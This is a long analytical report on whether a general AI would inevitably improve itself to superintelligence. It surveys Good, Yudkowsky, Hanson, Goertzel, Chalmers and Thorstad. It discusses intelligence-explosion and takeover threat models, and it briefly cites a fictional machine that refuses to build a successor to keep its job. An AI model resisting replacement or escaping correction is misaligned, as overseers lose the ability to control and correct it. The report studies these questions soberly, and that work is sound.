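# Would a general AI inevitably improve itself to transhuman levels, or is there only a chance that it would?

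## What do the two claims say?

AI systems already help build AI systems by writing code for their successors and finding more efficient algorithms. Each gain can make the next system better at this work. This loop is called recursive self-improvement. Since the 1960s, a number of mathematicians, philosophers and computer scientists have argued that a sufficiently capable machine that joined the loop would quickly push AI far beyond human ability, which they call an intelligence explosion.

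Some people hold that a general AI, a machine with roughly the full range of human intellectual ability, is bound to improve itself until it far surpasses humans. Others hold only that there is a real chance of this, and that the harm could be great enough to justify work on the problem now. The two claims need different evidence, and a good objection to one may not count against the other.

### Good's argument of 1965

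The British statistician I. J. Good gave the argument its classic form in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He imagined a machine that far outdoes even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, he argued, the machine could design better machines, "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion,'" and human intelligence would fall far behind. Such a machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". The philosopher David Chalmers, in *The Singularity* (2010), and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Intelligence Explosion FAQ* both quote the passage but end the quotation just before that proviso.

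Good's "unquestionably" covers the step from an ultraintelligent machine to an explosion and leaves open whether anyone will build the machine. In his conclusions he called it "more probable than not" that someone would build one within the twentieth century and that it would lead to an explosion. So he was all but certain that such a machine would lead to an explosion, but gave the whole sequence somewhat better than even odds of happening by 2000. The century ended without such a machine, so his dated forecast failed and his conditional claim went untested.

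The second gap, which matters more for the question about general AI, is that Good's machine starts out far above every human, whereas a general AI starts at about human level. B. V. Bowden had said on British television in 1962 that there was no point in building a machine with a man's intelligence, since it is easier to make human brains by the usual method. Good answered that if people could build a machine of ordinary intellectual attainments, it seemed "fairly probable" that they could build an ultraintelligent one for twice the money. He was describing a probable result of more spending, not a certain result of self-improvement. His certainty was about a later step, so citing him for the certainty of a rise from human level to far beyond it is a mistake.

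### Four terms

General AI here means a system that can do roughly the full range of human intellectual work, including AI research. The definition includes research so that an argument from general AI to self-improvement doesn't need to add that ability as a further assumption. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at Google DeepMind, sets the bar for artificial general intelligence (AGI) at the median human on most cognitive tasks, and Chalmers sets his at the average human. The median human cannot do AI research, so a machine that only matched that person might transform the economy and still contribute little to its own improvement. In practice, the first AGI may not fall far short of the definition used here, since Genewein and colleagues expect it to be superhuman at many tasks already.

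Transhuman level, or superintelligence, means ability far above that of the best humans across most intellectual work. Chalmers suggests that a superintelligence would be at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. MIRI uses the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition, an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field, and admits that "much" and "practically" are vague. Genewein and colleagues compare the machine with organisations instead of individuals. It should reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010, and it should need perhaps a tenth of the time. A system could meet Bostrom's standard and still fall far short of this one. Neither standard requires omnipotence, and a superintelligence would still face physical and computational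 limits.

The differences over recursive self-improvement go deeper, because writers use the term for different events. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord, in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), applies it whenever one AI system helps to make a second, the second helps to make a third, and so on, even if humans still do almost all of the work. The gains may explode, settle into a modest speed-up or quickly fizzle out. The AI company Anthropic, in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), reserves the term for an AI system that designs and develops its own successor fully autonomously, and adds that "We are not there yet". By Ord's definition the process has already begun, though slowly, and he lists an AI-designed algorithm for multiplying matrices among the early examples. Ord and Anthropic could therefore agree on every fact and still disagree about whether recursive self-improvement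 has begun.

Other definitions fall in between. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) requires a system to improve its capacity to improve, not just its performance at tasks. It cites the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy's distinction between weak self-improvement, which optimises within a fixed method and meets diminishing returns, and strong self-improvement, which upgrades the method of improving. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* (2026) uses a looser definition, in which people, AI agents, automated tests and computing infrastructure can form the loop together. No single program needs to rewrite itself, but the gains of one cycle must add to the capacity for the next.

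*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) finds the use of "recursive self-improvement" so inconsistent that it builds its analysis on another term. If a technology only has to contribute to its own improvement, the paper notes, almost every technology in human history qualifies. That is a fair objection to the broad sense, but this report still uses it: AI systems help to build better AI systems, which in turn help to build still better ones, whatever the size of the gains. We use this definition because it leaves open how far the process will go once it has started.

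"Intelligence explosion" has a similar problem. Cunningham and colleagues define it as AI capabilities going to infinity in finite time. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers and gave them a definition with exponential growth and a point past which the process no longer needs human intervention. Exponential growth never reaches infinity in finite time, so an event could meet the second definition but not the first. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) describe a chain of events that leads "fairly rapidly" from human-level AI to systems far more capable than humanity as a whole, without specifying a growth curve.

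This report uses "intelligence explosion" to mean a rapid rise to transhuman level through recursive self-improvement, without implying that anything becomes infinite. Chalmers notes that the laws of physics rule out endless growth, even in a classical universe if energy is finite. If an explosion had to be infinite, it would therefore be impossible, and a critic could correctly deny that one would happen even if machines far surpassed humans. Ord doubts that anyone working in the field expects a literal infinity; modellers use curves that go to infinity because they may fit part of the rise before something stops it.

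### How one sentence becomes several claims

Even with the terms defined, the sentence "general AI will improve itself to transhuman level" could be a prediction that general AI will arrive, or only a claim about what would happen if it did. Good's views on these two claims differ widely. Chalmers adds a further condition, "absent defeaters", meaning obstacles such as a disaster, a decision not to proceed or active prevention.

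"A general AI" can also mean every such system or at least one. Good mentions a science-fiction story in which a machine refuses to design a better one because it does not want to lose its job. A single real machine like that would disprove the claim about every system. It would hardly affect the claim about at least one, and one transhuman system may be enough for some dangers. Suppose, for illustration, that fifty general AIs exist and that each has an independent 5% chance of rising to transhuman level. The chance that at least one does is then about 92%. Independence is a generous assumption, though, because the systems would probably share methods, chip suppliers and governments. If whatever stops one of them stops them all, the chance stays at 5%.

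Muehlhauser and Salamon write only that "we may see" an intelligence explosion. The 25 researchers whom Field and colleagues interviewed agreed that recursive improvement is possible but disagreed about timelines, and the academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than the staff of leading AI companies. These 25 were the only ones to accept out of 182 people invited, so even their agreement may not extend to the whole field.

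The two claims also involve how far AI would improve and how fast. Chalmers distinguishes AI that is more intelligent than the most intelligent human from AI that is far beyond that point, and treats the step between them as a separate premise. Progress could stall between the two levels. He allows decades for each step, though he thinks years would not be an unreasonable guess. If AI reached transhuman levels only after a century of joint work by people and machines, it would still have reached them, but few would call that an explosion. A claim that AI will "eventually" reach those levels cannot be refuted at any date.

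The table gives some of the readings. Each needs a different kind of evidence against it.

| What the speaker may mean | What would make it false |
|---|---|
| Every general AI is certain to reach transhuman level | One general AI that never does |
| Once general AI exists, at least one system is all but certain to get there within decades | A substantial chance that every system stalls or that people hold all of them back |
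| General AI will arrive, and at least one system will get there | The same, or a world in which nobody builds general AI |
| Once general AI exists, at least one system will probably get there within decades | A chance of one half or less |
| There is a real chance that at least one system will get there | Good grounds for thinking the chance negligible |
| A general AI could get there in principle | A proof that none can |
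| A general AI will go on improving without limit | Any finite ceiling, even one far above human level |

### The two claims in careful form

A careful defender of the inevitability claim would say that once a general AI exists, at least one line of AI systems is all but certain to reach transhuman level within decades through recursive self-improvement. Versions that cover every system or set no limit are too easy to refute. The careful version is compatible with some systems stalling or refusing, and with general AI never arriving. But the defender must count everything that might stop the whole process, such as a lack of computing power or a government ban. If the combined chance of these were one in five (an illustrative figure), the claim would be false, because an 80% chance is likely but not all but certain. Adding "unless something prevents it" replaces the claim with a more modest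 one.

The probability claim has two parts. The first is that there is a non-negligible chance that general AI will arrive and that at least one line of systems will then improve itself to transhuman levels. The second is that the harm that could follow is so large that the expected harm is high.

Expected cost is the probability of a harm multiplied by its size. As an illustration, a 1% chance of an accident that would kill a million people has an expected cost of 10,000 lives. For a transhuman AI the probability is itself a product:

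P(harm) = P(general AI arrives) × P(rise to transhuman level, given general AI) × P(harm, given the rise)

With purely illustrative values of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, the result is 0.01. Only the middle factor concerns self-improvement. (The formula counts harm by this route alone; AI could do damage in other ways.)

Good reasoned along these lines in 1965, though about a benefit. He took an estimate that the economist J. M. Keynes had been worth at least 100,000 million pounds to the world, and valued an ultraintelligent machine at perhaps a million times that sum, "although the sign is uncertain", since humanity might become redundant. He doubted that more than a thousandth of the Keynes estimate would be made available to build the machine. The machine's value would be a billion times that outlay, so on his figures a tiny chance of success would have covered the cost. The probability claim multiplies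 chance by value in the same way, but for the case in which the value is negative.

Refuting the inevitability claim therefore does not affect the probability claim. An outcome that is not almost certain could have a probability of 60% or one in a billion. Cunningham and colleagues dispute the "unquestionably" because an explosion may not follow if new ideas become harder to find or if the loop runs short of some input. But they do not rule out that AI progress could soon start to accelerate without any growth in outside inputs. Anthropic likewise calls recursive self-improvement, as it narrowly defines the term, "not inevitable", and warns that it could come before most institutions are ready.

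Proving the inevitability claim also wouldn't show that the expected harm is high, because the claim doesn't cover whether general AI will arrive or whether a transhuman machine would do harm. Good had no doubt about the intelligence explosion, yet he opened his paper by stating that human survival depends on building the machine early.

Defenders of the probability claim also have to support it. Chalmers holds that "even a small chance" of an explosion is reason enough to think about what form it might take, and that seems right. But a coherent account of how an explosion could happen shows at most that the chance is above zero, and it could still be one in a billion. Showing that the chance is high enough to justify spending large sums of money or changing the law takes evidence about how better AI would affect research, which inputs would run short, and what people would choose to do.

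## Who has made each claim?

Hardly anyone has said outright that a general AI is certain to make itself superintelligent. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI theorist who co-founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (SIAI, later renamed MIRI) in 2000, comes closest. He has been more confident about AI that starts well above the best human minds than about AI that starts near human level. Several of his critics disputed other claims, such as that the result would kill everyone or that one project would pull far ahead of the rest.

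### Yudkowsky's early writing

In *Creating Friendly AI* (2001), Yudkowsky advised designers to err towards assuming a more powerful and more independent AI than they expected, as bridge engineers plan for much heavier traffic than they forecast. Someone can adopt this safety margin while thinking such an AI fairly unlikely. Around 2006 he wrote that an AI "might increase in intelligence extremely fast", and gave recursive self-improvement as the reason to suspect "this possibility". He argued that human discoveries lead to further discoveries but the human brain has hardly changed in ten thousand years, whereas an AI could rewrite the part of itself that makes discoveries. "Might" and "possibility" fit the probability claim, though neither indicates how large the probability is.

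Yudkowsky's wording was stronger by 2008. In *Hard Takeoff*, a blog post from that year, he compared self-improvement with reinvesting the interest on a bond. A constant investment gives steady growth, y = mt, where m is the rate of return and t is time. If the returns are reinvested, growth depends on what has already accumulated, dy/dt = my, so it is exponential. An AI that rewrites its own algorithms would create a whole chain of such feedback loops. Yudkowsky thought that the process "should either peter out rapidly" or "go FOOM", his word for a rise too fast for people to react to. A gradual rise would need exactly the right law of diminishing returns, which he called "unlikely".

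A commenter asked how Yudkowsky could rule out a slow rise when he had just said that nobody could calculate the trajectory. Yudkowsky answered that human timescales are a narrow slice of the possible speeds, so an AI would probably be far slower or far faster. Another reader pointed out that m in the equation can take any value, with no line between fast and slow. That is a good objection to the equation, which gives smooth growth over centuries if m is small enough. Yudkowsky's claim that the rise would be either far slower or far faster depends on his intuition about how the loops combine.

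Yudkowsky placed "the real FOOM" at the point where an AI can do AI theory as human researchers do. A general AI can do that by definition, so he was predicting a rapid rise for general AI, even though the first half of the either-or seems to leave room for one that stalls. He used the words "expect", "should" and "unlikely", which fall short of certainty, but his 2008 position was close to the inevitability claim.

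### The debate with Hanson

The post was part of a long public debate with Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, which Hanson and Yudkowsky (2013) later collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*. Hanson asked his readers to imagine a company called UberTool, whose tools are good for improving one another. The company keeps the improvements to itself until it can burst out and dominate most industries. He asked what it would take to convince an investor that the plan had even a tiny chance of working.

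Hanson then gave the real example of Douglas Engelbart, a computer pioneer who proposed in 1962 to use computers to build tools that would help his team build better tools. By 1968 the team could demonstrate the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. But it never became radically productive, even at improving its own tools, and it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Hanson concluded that most tools need thousands of small insights, which usually accumulate across a large community of builders and users. He asked why anyone should expect a small team of AI minds to do better than UberTool if UberTool was implausible.

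Yudkowsky answered that Engelbart's loop never improved the thing doing the improving. Natural selection produces better animals but seldom improves how selection itself works. Similarly, people produce better science, but their brains stay the same. Rare changes to the underlying process, such as the evolution of sex, sped up everything that followed. A self-improving AI, he argued, would have no part of that process that it couldn't change.

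Hanson tested Yudkowsky's theory against history. The three big accelerations he could measure came with the first humans, farming and industry, and were similar in size. Yudkowsky's theory implies that the first should be much larger than the others, and that writing and science should have caused the other two. Hanson thought it more plausible that farming led to writing. He said scientific thinking had appeared in many places without producing much, and guessed that networks of specialists had made industry possible. He added that an AI able to change its own design might lack the wisdom to change it usefully. Yudkowsky replied that he was being "overinterpreted" and that he had not thought of farming as a major innovation. The exchange left his theory with less historical support than he had claimed, though three accelerations are a small sample for testing any theory.

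Hanson accepted that growth could be fast. Yudkowsky described him as predicting that the economy would double every month after the next great innovation, and complained that this was too slow for a self-improving AI. They disagreed mainly about who would gain. Hanson (2011) reported the motion for their live debate in *Hanson Debating Yudkowsky, Jun 2011*. It was that the first movers in an intelligence explosion "will quickly control a much larger fraction of their new world" than those in earlier revolutions did, which presupposed that the explosion would happen. Yudkowsky led by 45 votes to 40 before the debate, and Hanson led by 33 to 32 afterwards.

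Hanson carefully summarized the view he was attacking, writing that Yudkowsky thought a single computer "could well" go in a few days from below human intelligence to being able to take over the world. Yudkowsky later wrote that Hanson had described only one of several possible trajectories, "albeit a major one". But Hanson's objection is mostly to the idea that a single system would improve much faster than the others, and AI could also reach transhuman levels through a thousand firms trading improvements.

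Bryan Caplan, another economist at George Mason, agreed with Hanson that any superintelligence would come gradually and in many places, but was surprised that Hanson found superintelligence plausible at all. Caplan wrote at Econlib (2013) that people can imagine someone so clever that he makes himself cleverer still, but that observation is a better guide to the world than imagination. His objection, unlike Hanson's main one, applies to the probability claim.

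### Possible or likely: the dispute of 2010

In the summer of 2010, Alexander Kruel, posting as XiXiDu on the discussion site LessWrong, asked for the evidence behind the institute's views. In *Should I believe what the SIAI claims?* he called them a "castle in the air", a set of estimates that supported one another without resting on data. A long reply, evidently by Yudkowsky, corrected him about the structure of the argument. It said that rapid self-improvement was the conclusion of many "disjunctive lines of reasoning", separate routes any one of which would be enough. Muehlhauser and Salamon made the same point in 2012, arguing that people underestimate outcomes that can come about in many ways. That is true of outcomes in general, but several routes add up to a high probability only if some of them are likely in themselves or they do not all fail together. The reply to Kruel gave no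 figures for any of the routes. It told him to compare a future in which AI goes FOOM with one in which it does not, and ask which made more sense.

On 29 October the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who had once held the title of Director of Research at the institute, published an essay against what he called its "Scary Idea". As Goertzel (2010) defined it in *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)*, the idea was that building advanced AI without a design that is provably safe is "highly likely to lead to an involuntary end for the human race". He could find no clear argument for this in print, so he assembled one from four premises:

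- A mind picked at random from all possible minds would probably not be friendly to humans.
- Human values are complex and fragile, so an AI whose values were only roughly human could soon drift away from them.
- Hard takeoffs are "fairly likely" once AI reaches a certain level, and humans could do little to stop them.
- A hard takeoff that does not start from a provably friendly design is highly likely to produce an AI with no respect for people's right to exist.

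Goertzel found the first premise reasonably plausible but had more trouble with the rest. He accepted that a hard takeoff was possible but did not know how to estimate the odds. He thought it was very unlikely to happen before an AI had clearly shown the general intelligence of a highly intelligent human, and he expected progress to that level to be somewhat gradual. His main complaint was that showing that something scary is "possible" is very different from having an argument that it is "likely".

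Goertzel's account of the other side deserves some caution. He emphasised that he was summarising what he had often heard and read, not quoting any particular thinker at the institute. He wrote the essay after commenters had swamped his blog, including one who compared his work to the Holocaust and who, he guessed, was probably not directly affiliated with the institute. His wording also grew stronger, from "highly likely" to "almost sure to kill us all", and elsewhere he contrasted his own radical ideas with telling researchers that they are "bound to kill everybody". His premise about takeoffs stayed at "fairly likely", which is weaker than what Yudkowsky had written in 2008. Goertzel was therefore mainly attacking a claim of near-certain harm. He said less about whether AI would reach transhuman level, and was undecided on that question.

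Three days later, Kruel used Goertzel's distinction between possible and likely as the motto for *What I would like the SIAI to publish*, a formal request for a paper from the institute. He asked for the institute's subjective probabilities and the decision procedure it had used to make friendly AI its top priority. He wanted the paper to weigh gradual, controllable development against an intelligence explosion, compare AI with other risks to human survival, count the harm that slowing research might do, and explain why most AI scientists disagreed.

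Some who replied thought he was asking for too much. One commenter wrote that nobody needed to show that an AI without proven safeguards was "almost certain to destroy humanity". It was enough to show that it was possible, since good engineers design for the worst case. Another answered that a sufficiently low probability is negligible compared with other risks and other ways of reducing them, and commenters went on to argue about how to calculate with tiny probabilities. The second commenter was right that possibility alone is not enough, because engineers also choose which worst cases to design for.

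Another reply was that there were no data, only intuitive guesses accurate to within a factor of ten, and that publishing them would give people who had already made up their minds something to attack. Kruel said he wanted only formulas into which readers could put their own values, not numbers that would survive peer review. If those guesses were the best anyone had, that counts heavily against the inevitability claim, because nobody can be almost certain based on such rough guesses. They are compatible with the probability claim as long as the lower ones are not negligible.

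In the thread, Goertzel wrote that he "strongly" suspected a formal version of the argument would give a very broad spread of probabilities. He thought nobody could then say confidently that advanced AI without a provably friendly design would almost certainly have bad consequences, or that it almost certainly wouldn't. The result would therefore support neither the Scary Idea nor "complacency about AGI safety". A wide spread is compatible with a substantial risk. For example, if someone thinks a 1% chance and a 60% chance of disaster are equally plausible, the average is about 30%.

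The institute's later publications mostly put their claims in terms of probability. Muehlhauser and Salamon wrote that if human-level AI is created, there is "a good chance" that vastly superhuman AI will follow. One LessWrong commenter read Goertzel as accepting that statement and could not see why he still rejected the Scary Idea. The two positions are consistent, because a good chance of a takeoff that could end badly is a much weaker claim than a high likelihood of extinction. By January 2012 the two sides were talking politely. Muehlhauser and Goertzel (2012) opened their *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* with a list of points they agreed on, including that humanity is on a risky course. The following year Yudkowsky published a long technical report, *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, whose last chapter is titled "An Open Problem".

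Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) is the best-known statement of the probability claim. Both Goertzel and Kruel had named Bostrom as someone unconvinced by the institute. In the preface, he warned readers that he had deliberately placed each "might", "probably" and "almost certainly" in the book. From surveys of experts, he drew what he called a weak conclusion that human-level machine intelligence has a fairly sizeable chance of arriving by mid-century, and that it "might perhaps" lead to superintelligence fairly soon afterwards.

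### Yudkowsky and Caplan

Caplan returned to the subject in March 2016, when he published four statements by Yudkowsky (2016) on why unfriendly AI is a serious problem. In the third, Yudkowsky wrote that under scenarios "seeming more plausible than not", there is "the possibility of AIs gaining in capability very rapidly", though a deliberate effort to prevent this might succeed. Caplan objected that every scenario contains a "possibility" of almost anything, and asked for an unconditional probability with a time frame. The objection was fair, because Yudkowsky's statement would be true even if, for example, the scenarios had a 60% chance and rapid gains had a 5% chance within them, which would make the overall chance 3%.

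Yudkowsky immediately conceded that "only probabilities matter". He would not name a year for general AI, saying that nobody else had good knowledge of the timing either. But he said he would be "pretty shocked" if life as we know it were still going on two years after an AI passed an unrestricted Turing test, one that covers every human ability a judge can examine in an hour's conversation. This claim is much stronger than the "possibility" in his statement, and it can turn out to be false. He also thought a machine would have to be strictly superhuman to pass such a test, so here too his confidence concerned AI that starts above human level.

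The two men then made a bet, though it does not measure Yudkowsky's certainty. Caplan paid him $100, and Yudkowsky owes $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI with the wrong goals has not ended the world before 1 January 2030 (Caplan 2017). Caplan wins if any biological humans are still alive on the Earth's surface then.

Suppose Yudkowsky discounts future payments by 2% a year above inflation. The $200 is then worth about $155 to him today, and the bet favours him only if he puts the chance that the world will end above about 35%. That would be high, but far from certainty. But Yudkowsky wrote that the bet did "not necessarily represent a strong epistemic stance". He had lost two large bets in 2016 while Caplan kept winning his, so he asked Caplan, half in jest, to bet on the world's survival to put that winning streak to use. The bet also concerns only the end of the world, not self-improvement.

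### From Tallinn to the 2025 book

In September 2021 Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who funds work on AI risk, stated the inevitability claim when he tried to put Yudkowsky's position in his own terms. He pictured an AI that gets close enough to general intelligence as going over the edge of a pit, and said "it's bound to improve in catastrophic manner". Yudkowsky replied with the weaker claim that this was true "with quite high probability" of an AI that "gets high enough", unless people had made it accept correction.

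Yudkowsky thought the threshold for self-improvement to superintelligence should not be far above human level and might be below it. He wrote that John von Neumann, a mathematician often named among the cleverest people of the twentieth century, could "very likely" improve himself to superintelligence if he could think at high speed, read his own source code and try out modified copies of himself. For intelligence well above von Neumann's, Yudkowsky dropped "very likely" and made a "strong prediction" that things "go Foom". The lower the level, the less sure he was, but he warned that this doubt was not evidence that an AI must first get far above human level.

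Like Good, Yudkowsky was most confident about machines already far above human level. Many general AIs would start below von Neumann with those advantages, and his claim about them was weaker than "very likely". Applying his strong prediction to every general AI would therefore misstate his view, though his 2008 post makes that mistake somewhat understandable.

He also told Tallinn that larger training runs and more computing power might produce sudden gains without self-improvement. He treated this as a separate proposition. He conceded that deep learning had advanced much faster and earlier in the 2010s than his arguments to Hanson had suggested.

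In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, do not make their case depend on recursive self-improvement. They think superintelligence could arise through an intelligence explosion, but also through AI companies continuing to build more capable systems themselves. They use their strongest wording for the consequences, saying that everyone "will die" if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like current methods.

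## Does the argument for inevitability succeed?

The inevitability claim depends on recursive self-improvement, although the argument in Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book does not. Its defenders must explain why a machine that can do AI research would start a large increase in ability rather than a small one. Chalmers gave the most careful explanation in 2010, as a formal argument, so that anyone who rejected the conclusion would have to say which premise was wrong. The argument does not establish inevitability, and Chalmers did not claim that it did. Its conclusion holds only "absent defeaters", and its most important premise has little evidence behind it.

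### From AI to AI+ to AI++

Chalmers uses "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than any human, and "AI++" for superintelligence. His argument has three premises:

1. AI will arrive before long, absent defeaters.
2. If there is AI, AI+ will follow soon after, absent defeaters.
3. If there is AI+, AI++ will follow soon after, absent defeaters.

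It follows that AI++ will arrive before too long, absent defeaters. "Before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades.

The inevitability claim assumes that general AI exists, so the first premise matters least here. Chalmers supports that premise by arguing that the brain is a machine that people will eventually be able to emulate, and that if blind evolution could produce human intelligence, designers with foresight should be able to do so much faster. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom objected to the second argument on the grounds that evolution may have needed extraordinary luck, since intelligent observers would find themselves on a planet where intelligence evolved no matter how rarely that happens. In his 2012 reply to 26 commentaries on the paper, Chalmers gave the argument from evolution a secondary role.

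The second premise, which Chalmers calls the extension premise, depends on whether people build the first AI by an extendible method, meaning one they can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. Biological reproduction creates human-level intelligence but is not obviously extendible, because having better sex does not make the children more intelligent. Copying a brain more exactly also stops helping at some point. Chalmers expects hand-written programs, machine learning and artificial evolution to be extendible. The premise requires only a small step past the best humans, and it would fail only if human intelligence happened to lie at or near a peak, or at the limit of what humans can build. That would be a strange coincidence, so the premise looks fairly safe.

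The third is the amplification premise. Suppose the first AI+ is more intelligent than its creator by δ. Chalmers claims that, absent defeaters, it will create a machine more intelligent than itself by at least δ, that this machine will do the same, and so on. Enough steps of at least δ add up to AI++. The claim depends on his proportionality thesis, that whenever intelligence rises, skill at designing intelligent systems rises at least in proportion.

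He needs the thesis to hold only for one family of designs, and only for the number of steps it takes to reach AI++, which might be a hundred. He also doesn't need a single quantity called intelligence. His argument works with any capacity if having more of it makes a system proportionately better at building systems with more of it, as programming skill might, provided that other important abilities rise too. If each generation had 10% more of such a capacity than the last (an illustrative figure), it would grow a hundredfold in 49 generations.

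### Better every time, but never much better

Even if each machine can design a better one, it does not follow that ability will rise without end, though people often put the argument in this simpler form. Suppose ability starts at 100. If the gains in successive generations are 10, 5, 2.5 and so on, every machine is better than the one before it, but none passes 120. If the gains are 10, 10/2, 10/3 and so on, ability has no upper limit but takes 12,367 generations to double.

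| Gain in each generation | Ceiling | Generations needed to reach 200 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% of current ability | None | 8 |
| 10 points | None | 10 |
| 10, 10/2, 10/3, 10/4 ... | None | 12,367 |
| 10, 5, 2.5, 1.25 ... | 120 | Never |

In the third row, going from 200 to 300 would take more than 272 million generations. The number of years depends on the generation time, which is how long one full round of improvement takes. The first doubling would take about a thousand years at a month per round, or about 17 months at an hour per round, though training and testing a new system in an hour would be a remarkable feat.

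Chalmers was aware that gains might diminish. His example has gains of 10%, 5% and 2.5%, which compound to a ceiling about 21% above the starting point if the halving continues. The computer scientist Drew McDermott nevertheless called the argument unsound because a series of shrinking increases can approach a limit. Chalmers replied that he had defined each step as an increase of at least δ, so the steps cannot shrink towards nothing. That answers McDermott's objection to the logic, but the last two rows of the table now count against the premise instead. The argument still needs evidence, which a definition cannot provide, that real machines would behave like the first two rows.

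In the same reply, Chalmers described a teacher at a talk in Berkeley who had replaced Good's ultraintelligent machine with a "superteacher". By the same reasoning, a superteacher could teach even better teachers, because teaching teachers is one of the things teachers do, and there would "unquestionably" be a teaching explosion, though hardly anyone would expect one. Chalmers suggested that a teacher who is 10% better may not produce pupils who are 10% better at teaching, and that the limits of the human brain would bring diminishing returns. Designing AI may well be different, because a designer can change the pupil's brain. But then the argument for an explosion depends on facts about AI design that Good's sentence doesn't provide.

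Chalmers wrote that the prospects for a full-blown intelligence explosion may depend largely on the proportionality thesis, and that he was mildly disappointed that none of the 26 commentaries had focused on it.

### What could stop the process

Chalmers sorts the possible obstacles into three groups:

- Structural obstacles would mean that no capacity amplifies itself. Intelligence might have an upper limit close to the human level, humans might be unable to build anything more intelligent than themselves, or the gains might diminish.
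- Correlation obstacles would mean that the wrong capacity grows. Machines might become far better at programming without becoming much better at science, war or making peace.
- Manifestation obstacles would mean that people or machines could build more intelligent systems but don't. They might lack the resources or suffer a disaster, they might not want to, or someone might stop them.

Chalmers defines a defeater as anything that prevents intelligent systems from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems, so only the manifestation obstacles count. If he had included anything that prevents superintelligence, his conclusion would have been almost trivial, since it would say that superintelligence will come unless something prevents it. On his definition, diminishing returns would refute the argument, while a nuclear war or a ban would prevent superintelligence without refuting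 it. Chalmers accepts that resource limits could be classed either way, since a shortage of chips or energy could be described as leaving machines without the capacity to build successors or as keeping them from using it.

The phrase "absent defeaters" therefore makes the conclusion conditional. Someone could accept all three premises and still think superintelligence unlikely because they expect governments to forbid it. Chalmers thought the most likely defeater was a lack of will or active prevention, though he found it far from obvious that there would be any defeaters. He considered the reply that a single AI+ that greatly valued building its successors would make superintelligence inevitable. He thought this might be right if that machine came first, but that if others already existed, they might keep it in check.

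One of the 26 commentators, the physicist Frank Tipler, did argue for inevitability. In Chalmers's summary, Tipler claimed that the laws of physics require the universe to end in a particular kind of collapse, that only intelligence could bring this about, and that no carbon-based life could survive close enough to the end to do it. Chalmers expected most physicists to dispute several of these steps. He also pointed out that nothing in Tipler's argument ruled out an AI at or below human level causing the collapse, so even if the physics were right, the argument would not show that AI must reach transhuman levels.

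### Thorstad's five objections

The philosopher David Thorstad has since scrutinized the proportionality thesis, as Chalmers had hoped someone would. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, published in Philosophical Studies, Thorstad (2024) challenges the hypothesis that the intelligence of self-improving machines will grow at an accelerating rate until they are orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average human. He grants for the sake of argument that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that machines may approach the human level, but he disputes the assumptions about growth.

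He starts from the principle that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, meaning that a claim with a low prior probability needs strong support. Fast growth is common but seldom lasts. The world's population grew at an accelerating pace for much of the twentieth century, and a well-known 1960 model had it becoming infinite by 2026, but in 2019 the United Nations projected that it would level off at around 11 billion. This puts the burden of proof on people who predict an intelligence explosion, which seems fair, but it does not establish how low the prior probability should be.

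Good ideas also become harder to find. Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond where people catch the easy fish first. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than forty approved drugs in the United States, but by the 2000s it led to less than one. Rich countries raised spending on agricultural research by over 60% between 1971 and 1991, yet growth in crop yields fell by 15%. The number of transistors on a chip kept doubling about every two years, a trend known as Moore's law, but economists estimate that research productivity in semiconductors fell eighteen-fold between 1971 and 2014. Thorstad argues that AIs doing research would face the same decline, because the remaining problems are harder no matter who works on them. He concedes that part of the decline comes from having to master a growing stock of knowledge, which machines do better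 than people.

The third objection is that bottlenecks would limit growth. If nine-tenths of the work in an algorithm became instantaneous and the rest could not speed up, the whole algorithm would run only ten times faster. Better hardware also requires mines, factories and power stations, which nobody can make thousands of times more efficient overnight. Thorstad first says that a single bottleneck is enough to slow growth, and later that it would be enough to halt an intelligence explosion. His arithmetic supports the first claim better than the second, because if AI research as a whole ran ten times faster, it would still do a decade's work in a year.

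Fourth, there are physical limits. The transistors in the best chips are only about ten times as wide as a typical atom, packing them more densely produces dangerous amounts of heat, and a new chip factory costs billions of dollars. Chalmers agrees that such limits exist but argues that evolution is unlikely to have stopped close to them, so there could be much room between the best human mind and the physical limit. Thorstad's evidence shows that one route to improvement is getting harder and more expensive, which counts more against rapid improvement than against eventually reaching a high level.

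Thorstad's last objection is that intelligence grows much more slowly than the computing power behind it. He relies on a 2022 survey by Neil Thompson and colleagues, which covered chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and the modelling of underground oil reservoirs. In each field, computing power had grown exponentially while performance had improved only linearly. He adds that the best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022. If intelligence grew in proportion, computers would have become about 33 million times more intelligent in fifty years, which few people would accept.

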